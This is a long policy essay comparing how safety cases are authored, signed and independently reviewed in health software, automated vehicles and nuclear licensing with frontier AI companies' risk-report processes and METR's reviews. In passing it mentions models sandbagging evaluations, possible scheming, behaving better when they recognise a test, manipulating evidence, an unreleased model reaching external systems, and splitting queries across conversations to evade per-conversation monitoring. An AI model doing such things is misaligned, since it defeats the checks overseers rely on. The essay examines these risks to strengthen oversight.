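The closest existing precedent for AI is in the English health service. Two NHS standards govern the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use it. Both require the organisation to appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer (CSO). The CSO reviews the risks, makes sure the organisation has managed them before the software goes live, and gives what NHS England calls "clinical sign-off that the technology can be used safely in practice". The documents the CSO signs include a safety case. Health software now includes AI systems, so registered clinicians already sign safety cases for them.

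A CSO must be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or social worker, and must know how to manage clinical risk. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* describes the role as a combination of health informatics, clinical practice and safety engineering, and says that safety engineering is often the part CSOs have to learn. It says that a surgeon who acts as a CSO should be as confident writing a safety case as repairing a hernia. Registration is evidence only of the surgeon's clinical competence, so the organisation still has to establish that the surgeon is competent to write a safety case, just as a nuclear licensee would.

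An AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes shows why the CSO should be a clinician. The tool might occasionally drop a negative, so that "no chest pain on exertion" becomes "chest pain on exertion", or record an allergy to the wrong drug. A software engineer can measure how often this happens, but a clinician knows which of these errors could lead to a dangerous prescription, and whether a doctor who is running forty minutes late will really read the draft before approving it. If the safety case relies on the doctor reading the draft, a CSO who has worked in a busy clinic is the right person to object.

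But the same CSO may be poorly placed to judge whether the error rate will be the same for patients with strong accents, or after the supplier replaces the underlying language model. They can refuse to sign without evidence on both points, but someone else has to judge whether that evidence is good.

Safehand says that a CSO who does not feel experienced or informed enough must not sign without getting advice. A CSO should also do far more than sign someone else's document, and should help identify the hazards, gather the evidence and build the case. The CSO is then well informed when signing, but can end up approving an argument that they helped to write. The manufacturer may employ the CSO, or may contract the role out for as little as a day a month once the product is stable. Safehand, which sells this service, says the typical set of documents is around 35,000 words long.

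Safehand is firm that the organisation's top management, not the CSO, is accountable for clinical safety if the case is wrong, "contrary to what is often said". A CSO who signs an incomplete, unjustified or unfounded safety case could still face professional risk, and Safehand tells CSOs to check that their indemnity covers the work. It gives no example of a regulator punishing anyone for signing such a case. The risk is plausible, since a doctor's regulator can act on dishonest or careless work outside the clinic, but it is hard to know how seriously CSOs need to take it.

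The standard's wording weakens the threat further, because it requires registration with "an appropriate professional body", and not every professional body can stop someone from practising. The General Medical Council can bar a doctor from medicine, but the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, cannot. A doctor who belonged only to the BMA could still arguably meet the requirement as written. According to Safehand, NHS England intends the body to have the power to stop a person practising, and accepts registration abroad. Safehand has doubts about accepting registration abroad, and reasonably so, since an overseas regulator is unlikely to hear about a bad safety case in England.

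The standards are also weaker in law than they sound. NHS England calls them mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since strengthened the powers behind such standards. An amendment in force since July 2025 changes the duty to "must comply", and another, in force since February 2026, allows it to cover IT providers. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers.

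Compliance has been poor. Research reported by BMJ Group, based on freedom of information requests to NHS organisations in England, found 14,848 digital health technologies in use. About 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* adds that 211 organisations responded and that they had the equivalent of 1.1 full-time CSOs on average. Each organisation therefore had about 70 products on average and roughly one person to sign for them. These figures cover organisations that use the software, and manufacturers may do better. But refusing to sign has little force if most products go into use without anyone asking for a signature.

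NHS England consulted on both standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It asked whether they should still require a CSO, what minimum qualifications a CSO should have, and whether experienced people who are not registered professionals should be able to do the job, perhaps with extra training or under supervision. It also asked whether the guidance should cover AI, because its focus groups had found that the current standards do not deal with AI adequately.

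Opening the role to unregistered people might well produce better safety cases, because a good safety engineer could then sign. But an unregistered signatory would not answer to an outside body that could end their career. NHS England is in effect asking whether the CSO is there mainly for competence or for accountability, and the present rules do not guarantee that one person will provide both.

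### Nominated individuals for automated vehicles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does without a professional register. A company that is, or wants to be, responsible for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information that bears on their safety. Withholding safety information that the company has a duty to provide can also be an offence. A more serious offence applies if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under section 26, an individual whom the company has nominated for the information in question also commits the offence.

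Liability depends on whom the company nominated, whatever their profession. A court can convict this person, but nobody can strike them off a professional register. The section had not come into force when the Act was published, and *Automated transport*, from the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), lists several sets of regulations that have to follow before the scheme is complete. The rules on who may be nominated could therefore still become stricter.

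The Act makes the nominated individual responsible for the information the company submits, not for how the vehicle behaves. If a car kills someone in a way that the company honestly failed to foresee, the individual commits no offence under section 26. If the company knew that the car misread temporary road signs and left this out of its submission, the individual may have committed one. One person can reasonably be asked to make sure that a submission is true and complete, but not to guarantee that a car will never misread a sign.

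### What one person could sign for a frontier model

That distinction helps with frontier models. Suppose a risk report concludes that a new model poses a low risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. The company has tested whether the model helps untrained people plan laboratory work better. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitors conversations for attempts to get round the refusals.

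One person could vouch for the record by stating that the company ran these tests on this model, that the report gives the results correctly, and that it omits nothing that would change a reader's mind. To do this honestly, they would need access to the raw results and the authority to question the staff. They would also have to check that the model on sale is the one the company tested, since developers often continue training after the first evaluations. A careful person with no special talent for machine learning could do much of this.

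It takes experts to judge whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. A biologist could say whether the tasks cover the steps at which untrained people usually fail. But the result also depends on whether the testers got the best performance out of the model, and on whether the model might have performed badly on purpose. Few biologists could judge that, so at least two people would have to sign.

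A claim that the safeguards will stop determined attackers is even harder to certify, because no security specialist could honestly certify that nobody will ever find another way in. A specialist could certify that a team of a certain size spent three weeks attacking the safeguards, and could describe which attacks worked and what the company then fixed.

Some reports also have to argue that the model is not scheming. There is no accepted test for this, so a professional who signed that claim would be guessing. Readers would learn more if the signatory stated which investigations the company carried out, what it found and how the model might have escaped detection.

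The final claim is that the remaining risk is acceptable, and no professional should certify this alone. A structural engineer who seals the drawings for a block of flats certifies that the design complies with the building code, which sets how strong the building must be. Frontier AI has no equivalent code, so the signatory would have to choose the standard and then declare that the model met it. An executive or a regulator can decide to accept a risk and explain why, but an engineer's seal should not present that decision as an expert finding.

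A signature on an entire frontier risk report would therefore cover too much. Signatures on its parts could mean a lot if each signatory wrote down exactly what they were vouching for.

### Signing by discipline

No individual can master a frontier model, which is the usual objection to having a named professional sign, but the same is true of a hospital building. No single engineer understands its foundations, medical gas supply, wiring and ventilation well enough to seal all the drawings, so each seals only the part they are competent to judge. American codes of engineering ethics allow one engineer to take responsibility for coordinating a whole project and to seal its documents, as long as the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have sealed their own.

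A frontier developer could divide its risk report in the same way, with a biologist, a security specialist and an expert in model evaluation each signing a part. The NHS may also move towards dividing responsibility, because NHS England asked in its consultation whether the standards should define a role supporting the CSO and set clearer responsibilities for related roles.

Separate signatures could easily leave a gap between the parts, like the one in the Massachusetts plans, which covered the pipes but left out the sensors that controlled the pressure in them. In the imaginary risk report, the refusals specialist might accept that the model answers some borderline questions, assuming that monitoring will catch anyone who asks a suspicious series of them. The monitoring specialist might have designed a system that looks at one conversation at a time, assuming that the model refuses anything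 dangerous. Each could sign their own part in good faith, and an attacker who spread the questions over twenty conversations would get through.

The coordinator's job is to find such mismatches. Every signatory would list what their part assumes about the other parts, and the coordinator would certify that someone competent had signed for each assumption. The work is demanding, but the coordinator need not be the company's best biologist or programmer. They mainly need persistence and the power to hold up the release.

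Dividing the work does not create an outside body to hold the signatories to account. Structural and electrical engineers have institutions that can recognise bad work in their field and discipline the person who signed it, but specialists in evaluating language models do not. The company could choose signatories who happen to be registered in another profession, but a medical regulator would struggle to judge a complaint that a doctor had misread a test of a chatbot. Before evaluators could have such an institution, somebody would have to set down what a competent evaluator knows, and many of the people who could do so are employed by the companies whose models they would be signing for.

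## The people who build the models write, and executives approve

At a frontier AI company, staff write the safety argument for a model, executives decide whether it is good enough, and no registered professional signs it. Anthropic has published an unusually explicit account of its process, so it is the easiest company to compare with a nuclear licensee.

### From draft to decision at Anthropic

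Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out four steps for a Risk Report. The company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually also comment. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models it covers. They then send the report, their decisions and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

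The board therefore usually learns of a decision after the executives have made it. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Requiring extra approval in this case is sensible, because any company in a race can make this argument about almost any model.

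*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the research centre GovAI, traces the post of RSO back to the first version of the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, according to AI Productivity. The 2026 policy describes the job but doesn't name the holder. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives notice of breaches. This means one person both interprets the standard and judges whether a report meets it.

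Anthropic publishes criteria for outside reviewers, who should have significant experience of evaluating dangerous capabilities, know how those evaluations can mislead, and have no financial interest in the company. The policy has no such list for the experts who write the report. They may well be excellent, and Anthropic presumably examines them closely before hiring them, since it competes hard for researchers. But a nuclear inspector would ask what the author's role requires and how Anthropic knows that each author meets those requirements, and neither answer is in the policy.

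The full procedure applies to the regular reports, which come out every three to six months. Models come out more often, and if Anthropic releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a critical post, quotes a system card in which the company says it "generally" follows the same internal process for these updates. Anthropic also reviews powerful models before its own staff use them. These early reviews are much shorter and, as thezvi notes, have mostly involved discussions among key stakeholders.

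### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes two internal reports, one on what the model can do and one on the safeguards against severe harm. SAG assesses how much risk would remain, and OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to launch and may accept that risk. A committee of the board oversees the process.

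SAG resembles a licensee's nuclear safety committee, which also advises but does not decide. Such advice matters most when leaders are reluctant to follow it, so knowing how often OpenAI's leaders have overruled the group would be useful.

The people in charge of this work have changed several times. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* reports that OpenAI moved one head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning. A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post and became an intern on a healthcare team, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI said at the time that it had brought all its safety governance under SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. By December 2025 it was advertising for a new head to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness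 lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the preparedness team's work among existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The statement does not mention a head of preparedness.

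OpenAI is also changing its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Three months later, it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

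None of this shows that the work passed to less competent people. But a nuclear licensee that reorganised its safety staff this often would have to show each time that the people in the new roles were competent. Outsiders who want to know whether the people in OpenAI's new roles are competent have to rely on job advertisements and a spokesperson's reply to a newspaper.

Samadi describes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as a more formal risk-management procedure. The company starts with tests meant to give early warning of dangerous abilities. It then estimates the risk before safeguards, adds safeguards, estimates the risk that remains and decides whether to accept it. When a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", the company also produces a safety case. Accepting the risk is a separate step from assessing it, much as sign-off is on a nuclear site. The company publishes model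 cards and reports under the framework, but discloses some information about serious unmitigated risks only to governments or other organisations.

xAI may have nobody in these roles. Elon Musk said some months before August 2026 that it had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety, a remark that thezvi calls "rather bonkers crazy, especially if true". If everyone is responsible, it is hard to see whose job it would be to write the safety argument, or to tell Musk that it was inadequate.

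### What one report discloses about its makers

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company's first report of this kind, lists Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky as its authors. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it inside the company. Anthropic finished the main draft on 20 August 2025, sent it for internal and external review, and edited it in response. The byline doesn't show who wrote which part or what qualified them to write it, but readers can look up what the authors have published and form a view.

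Anthropic dropped the byline from its next reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, has no author on its title page and no contributors section in its table of contents. The title page of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Mythos Preview, has no author either. Anthropic may have had good reasons. The February report covers chemical and biological weapons as well as sabotage by AI, so it probably had many more contributors than the pilot, and some of them may not want strangers to know that they work on weapons.

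The table compares the February report with the five nuclear roles. Anthropic published the report under version 3.0 of its policy. Samadi found the same chain of drafting and approval in version 3.1, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its log of changes as a minor revision. The outside assessor is METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers one section. "Anonymous" means that Anthropic describes a group without identifying its members, and "undisclosed" means that it has not made clear who, if anyone, had the job.

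| Role | On a British nuclear site | For Anthropic's February 2026 report | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Someone the licensee has shown to be competent for the role | Internal subject-matter experts | Anonymous; qualifications undisclosed |
| Checker | A competent person who goes over the author's work | Colleagues who gave internal feedback | Anonymous |
| Owner | The manager with direct responsibility for safety, who keeps the case valid | No clear equivalent; the RSO comes closest | Undisclosed |
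| Independent assessor | Someone outside both the group that wrote the case and the group that runs the plant | METR, for the section on automated research | Organisation named |
| Approver | A manager of suitable rank | The chief executive and the RSO | Named by office |

The approvers are easier to identify than the authors. One of the people who accepted the report was the chief executive, a post Dario Amodei publicly held in February 2026.

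The missing owner is a bigger gap than the missing byline. Models and safeguards change after the approvers have signed, and somebody has to notice when the report no longer describes them. Anthropic commits to keeping its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to tracking and reporting the differences. That is the owner's job, but Anthropic assigns it only to "we". The RSO oversees the policy as a whole, which is a broader role than that of a manager who knows when a particular claim in the report has stopped being true.

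Somebody at Anthropic clearly does some of this work. Three days after the April report came out, the company corrected it to make clear that staff had tested only one key component of the monitoring system by attacking it. The changelog records the correction but not who noticed the error or approved the new wording.

### Claude reads the draft

For its next Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic added its model Claude Mythos 5 as a reviewer. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

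Claude reviewed the draft section and called it candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly. Claude also criticised the redaction of an entire incident, which it rated among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. Anthropic published the review, called the criticisms fair, and said that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

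A nuclear manager who learned from a checker that a passage was too reassuring would be expected to send it back before signing. Anthropic deserves credit for printing criticism that it could have kept to itself, but it had that criticism before publication. It was short of time partly because of its own policy, which allows no more than 30 days between the date up to which a report covers the company's models and the date of publication. Anthropic published on the thirtieth day.

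Claude is not an independent assessor in the nuclear sense, and its review begins with the caveat that a Claude model is judging an assessment of Claude models. Nor does it have a job or registration to lose if it misses something. It may still be a useful checker, because it can read far more of the company's records in an afternoon than any colleague could. Even the report's critics use it this way. Thezvi, for example, credits Claude Opus with spotting a problem during editing that he had at first passed over.

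It is unclear whether Claude also drafted any of the August report. Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems, so it would be surprising if none of the authors had used it for prose. Under ONR's June 2026 guidance, a nuclear licensee would be expected to disclose such use, but Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports has no disclosure step.

If Claude did write part of the report, the only people known to have vouched for that part are the chief executive and the RSO, who approved the whole. They can't have checked every sentence of its 186 pages against the evidence. Anthropic expects AI systems to eventually do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider carefully whether an AI has manipulated the evidence. Someone will have to know which results came from an AI and which person checked them,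 and a human author responsible for that part of the report is the natural choice.

### Why insiders should write it

The people who train a model know things about it that an outside expert in safety cases might not think to ask about. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had again trained models on a large set of transcripts that it had meant to exclude. Thezvi quotes the causes: other websites had copied the transcripts before Anthropic's collaborators marked them for exclusion, staff had set up the filters wrongly, and teams had different ideas of what the filters were for. Anthropic's own staff found the problem while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model.

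The evidence is also new, and much of it calls for judgement. Anthropic's clearest tests no longer register improvements, because its models score too high on them. In February Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had reached one threshold, the ability to automate AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Someone who has worked with the model every day for months is better placed to make such an assessment than an outsider working from a checklist.

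Outsiders would struggle to take over the work even if the companies invited them, because they would need access to confidential records and a lot of time to understand them. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist even for external review of its reports, and it treats such review as an experiment.

Executives control the money and the staff. A chief executive can postpone a launch or move fifty engineers onto a security problem, while a safety specialist who thinks the risk is too high can only say so. A Risk Report also has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and skill in testing models doesn't help much with that.

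A nuclear licensee would agree with most of this, but it must also show that its insiders are competent and must have someone outside their group assess the most important cases.

Insiders can also know a model well but know little about the rest of the company. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors chatted with its models to provide feedback. The February report, published during those months, did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. In August Anthropic revised the February rating for that risk from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported. Somebody at Anthropic must have known how the platforms worked, but the report did not include that knowledge. An author who wrote the cooling-pump case from drawings alone would make the same kind of mistake.

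### When an author disagrees

The authors work for the company whose models they assess, and the chief executive who approves their report also wants the company to succeed. Anthropic will not accept an outside reviewer who has a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, a test that hardly any of its own staff could pass. The August report concludes that the benefits of Anthropic's work justify the risks, and thezvi remarks, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this."

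This arrangement can bias a safety case even if nobody gives an improper order. An author who gets one alarming result and one reassuring result might spend a week looking for a flaw in the first and an hour on the second. The author could report both results honestly, and the conclusion would still lean towards release. More subjective assessments leave more room for this bias.

The August report is some evidence that executives do not always push against caution. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its rating for the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It did so even though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". According to Claude's review, senior people had argued on both sides. The written argument did not settle the matter,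 and neither rating has a strict definition that could have settled it. An author who thought "medium" was right would have had no agreed standard to cite.

Anthropic has safeguards for staff who object. They can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and the company promises to protect those who make them. Since March 2026, its published procedure has also let employees make informal enquiries about possible breaches. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It also shows the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice a problem.

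These are substantial protections, but most of them are for people who think somebody has broken the policy. Suppose an author believes the evidence on biological weapons supports a rating of "medium", and the chief executive and the RSO approve the report with a rating of "low". The policy gives them the final decision, so they have not broken it. The author's objection may reach the board and the trust with the rest of the internal comments, but only after the approval. The third-party review that Anthropic commissions about once a year would probably not help either, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right answer. Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about the audits of the Nimrod safety case.

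The 2025 pilot named its four authors, which gave them one more way to object. Any of them could have asked Anthropic to remove their name, and people in the field would probably have noticed. The February 2026 report listed no authors, so the people who wrote it did not have this option.

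## Competent independent reviewers matter more than the authors' credentials

Anyone who writes a risk report has a stake in it. Even if the company would take bad news calmly, the author, after months on the argument, no longer notices some of its assumptions. Better credentials don't prevent this, because highly qualified people also get attached to their own arguments. A reviewer who took no part in the work finds it easier to say that the argument is wrong.

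A good reviewer also doesn't need to know who wrote the argument. Suppose a report concludes that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack because it failed a test, but the testers gave it ten minutes for a task that takes an hour. The conclusion doesn't follow, whether a professor or an intern wrote the report. A company that insisted on credentials might never receive a sound argument from someone without them.

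A reviewer's competence is probably also easier to test than an author's. Nobody yet knows what training prepares someone to write good frontier AI risk reports. But a company can test a prospective reviewer on a task close to the actual job, by giving them a flawed report and seeing what they find.

### Independent assessment on a nuclear site

ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) treats a reviewer as independent if they have no line-management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no part in developing the idea. The reviewer must also know enough to question the reasoning.

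Peer review may be an internal check by colleagues with other jobs in the company. A high-hazard case may also need a full independent assessment, which is more rigorous. ONR calls this an independent nuclear safety assessment.

These assessors can still be the licensee's employees, so ONR looks for arrangements that protect them. They should report to the most senior nuclear safety officer and, through that officer, have direct access to the board. They should be able to advise managers to stop work. If managers decide not to act on an assessor's formal letter of safety concern, they should reply and record their reasons. ONR also looks for arrangements that require the licensee to get the oversight team's agreement before a significant step, such as returning a plant to service. Anthropic's published policy gives no comparable power to the colleagues who comment on a draft Risk Report.

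ONR separates advising on a safety case from challenging it. An engineer who gives useful advice on how to justify a new controller for a cooling pump cannot then assess the case independently, because part of the argument is theirs.

Authors still need to be competent. Condition 12 applies to both authors and reviewers, and ONR expects independent challenge to duplicate the other safeguards, not replace them. A reviewer can spot a bad step in an argument much more easily than a fact that the author never collected. If the cooling-pump case leaves out the monthly sensor calibration, a reviewer who reads the case in an office will probably not notice.

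### The nuclear safety committee

The most hazardous cases also go to the licensee's nuclear safety committee. Licence Condition 13, which ONR explains in another guide for inspectors, requires the committee to have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. Five must attend each meeting, including an independent member. Their combined qualifications and experience must enable the committee to advise with authority on anything the licensee is likely to send it.

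The licensee must give ONR each committee member's name, qualifications, current posts and relevant experience. If ONR disagrees with an appointment, that person cannot stay on the committee. ONR has no such power over the people who write safety cases, so in this respect British licensing tests individual reviewers more strictly than individual writers.

ONR does not count employees, directors, contractors or consultants as independent, because they benefit from the licensee in some way other than through a committee member's fee. A retired employee may count, but not as the only independent member. Someone from a sister company may also count if the committee as a whole is balanced. Despite these fairly strict rules, a committee of seven could legally contain six insiders, and the one independent member would need courage to contradict them.

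The committee only advises. ONR doesn't want licensees to make the committee approve documents, since this would undermine its advisory role and executives are supposed to make the decisions. But a licensee that intends to reject the committee's advice must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons, and it must send ONR a full record of every meeting within 14 days. If OpenAI had to follow the same rule, a regulator would know how often the company's leaders had overruled the Safety Advisory Group.

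### How IEC 61508 sets the degree of independence

IEC 61508 requires a review called a functional safety assessment, and the reviewer must be more independent as the danger increases. The minimum is an independent person, who can work alongside the designers but must have had no part in the work under review. The next level is an independent department, and the highest is an independent organisation.

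Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* quotes the IEC standard's table of how independent the assessor must be at each safety integrity level. An independent person is enough at level 1. Level 2 requires an independent person or department, level 3 an independent department or organisation, and level 4 an independent organisation. Where there are two options, the company should prefer the more independent one if it has little experience of similar designs, or if the design is complex or new. A second table in the standard covers other parts of the system's life, such as the hazard analysis, and bases the required independence on how many people an accident could hurt and how badly.

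The chemical company that wants a level 3 system to stop a runaway reaction would therefore need at least a separate department to assess it. If the company had never built such a system, it should probably hire an outside assessor. It could easily find one, since firms such as Intertek (2026) sell independent assessments for level 3 and above.

Omron, which makes industrial controls, points to a note in the standard that lets a company's own people count as an "independent organisation" if they are skilled in this work and belong to a unit with separate management and resources. A frontier AI company could set up such a unit. Less independence would be hard to justify, because frontier models are new, complex and, by their developers' own account, potentially catastrophic.

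### What an assessor has to be able to do

The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), which four British professional bodies support, divides an assessor's competence into technical skills, behaviour and knowledge.

The technical skills include planning an assessment, judging a safety case and following up clues that suggest a problem. If a manager says in an interview that the alarms are tested weekly, the assessor should know to look at the test records. Assessors don't need every skill the authors have. They may never have run a hazard study, for example, although it helps to understand how one works. They need knowledge of the technology, the industry, the relevant law and standards, and neighbouring disciplines such as human factors. The behaviours the framework lists include resisting improper influence and recognising when independence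 is under threat.

The framework's three levels of competence come from an older guide. A supervised practitioner can work under someone more senior, while a practitioner has enough demonstrated experience to work alone. An expert understands why the industry does things as it does, knows how systems have failed and can work in novel situations. By that definition there can't be many experts on frontier AI, where every situation is novel and there have been few failures.

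Assessors support their claims of competence with evidence such as past projects, training records, qualifications and published papers. The buyer checks this evidence and may interview them, and must be competent enough to do this or take advice from someone who is. A team of assessors should explain in writing why its combined competence matches the system. The framework says that buyers do not usually specify behaviour when they hire an assessor. This is odd, because an assessor who gives way under pressure is of very little use.

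The Nuclear Institute's *Independent Oversight Competency Framework* (2025) gives behaviour much more weight. Of its 28 competences, 13 are personal skills, including the courage to challenge, the ability to influence people and willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Nine concern background knowledge, such as how regulators work, how companies justify nuclear operations and the recommendations in the industry's guide to good practice, the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025). The other six cover the work itself, from choosing what to inspect to reporting findings to directors.

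A member of the industry's oversight working group must first sponsor a candidate's evidence, confirming that it is good enough to submit. Two assessors then review it against the framework. Successful candidates become members or fellows of the Nuclear Institute and must confirm each year that they are keeping their training up to date. This is a better check than a CV that only the buyer reads, although neither framework mentions testing candidates on a flawed safety case.

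The nuclear framework sets a minimum standard for reviewers. It deliberately requires no specialist technical expertise, leaving each employer to specify what is needed. Reviewers are therefore accredited for their skill in challenging others, and the employer has to make sure that they understand the subject.

### A proposal for frontier AI auditors

Frontier AI has no equivalent accreditation. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes one. Under the same plan, outside auditors would use confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims. Three of the co-authors work at METR, which already does this kind of review.

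The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Unredacted safety cases, decision records, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples they check; sophisticated fraud |
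| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, process or decision | Deception that involves collusion or tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating |

An AAL-1 auditor largely relies on what the company tells it. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and verify most or all of its safety case, so this level is the closest equivalent to an independent nuclear safety assessment. Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, which a leading AI company could easily afford. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible.

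Auditors would need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Since few organisations have all of this, a lead auditor could hire subcontractors but would take responsibility for the whole audit. An AI company's internal audit team would not count as independent, no matter how separate its management is, so the plan is stricter than IEC 61508 on this point. Payment could not depend on the result, and auditors would avoid relying on one client for much of their income. They would also disclose conflicts of interest, and staff would wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

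The plan has large gaps, and its authors acknowledge most of them. There are no generally accepted audit criteria, so if an auditor disputed one of Anthropic's risk ratings, neither the auditor nor Anthropic's staff would have an accepted standard to cite. The assurance levels are preliminary sketches. Nobody has agreed how much a model has to change before its audit is out of date. As long as companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor may worry that it will lose the next job if its report is harsh.

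### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of three Anthropic reports show what outside review can already achieve. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Anthropic's models, acting on their own, would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not. This was more access than it had ever had for an evaluation. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and Bowman and colleagues released its review along with an internal one.

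The second review was more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It doubted that Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour were sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It agreed with the overall conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak.

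In the third review, in May, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that rated the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research as very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to prove much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

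Anthropic's own experts and the colleagues who read their draft did not catch the miscount or the weak survey. METR found both, and nobody outside Anthropic needed to know who the authors were. This is good support for applying the competence test to the reviewer.

The reviews had some effect on the reports. Anthropic sent METR a revised sabotage report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers that version, still found places where more analysis would help. METR also expected changes to the section on automated research and wrote an updated review to cover them. That review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), repeats the verdict that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR publishes its reviews of the original and revised versions side by side and recommends the original. This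 is sensible because a review of only the corrected text would not show how much needed correcting.

None of these reviews could have stopped a launch. A nuclear licensee has to finish its assessment before the activity starts, but Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR reviewed the sabotage report. Those weeks had passed without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without that evidence. A reviewer deciding before the release would not have had it.

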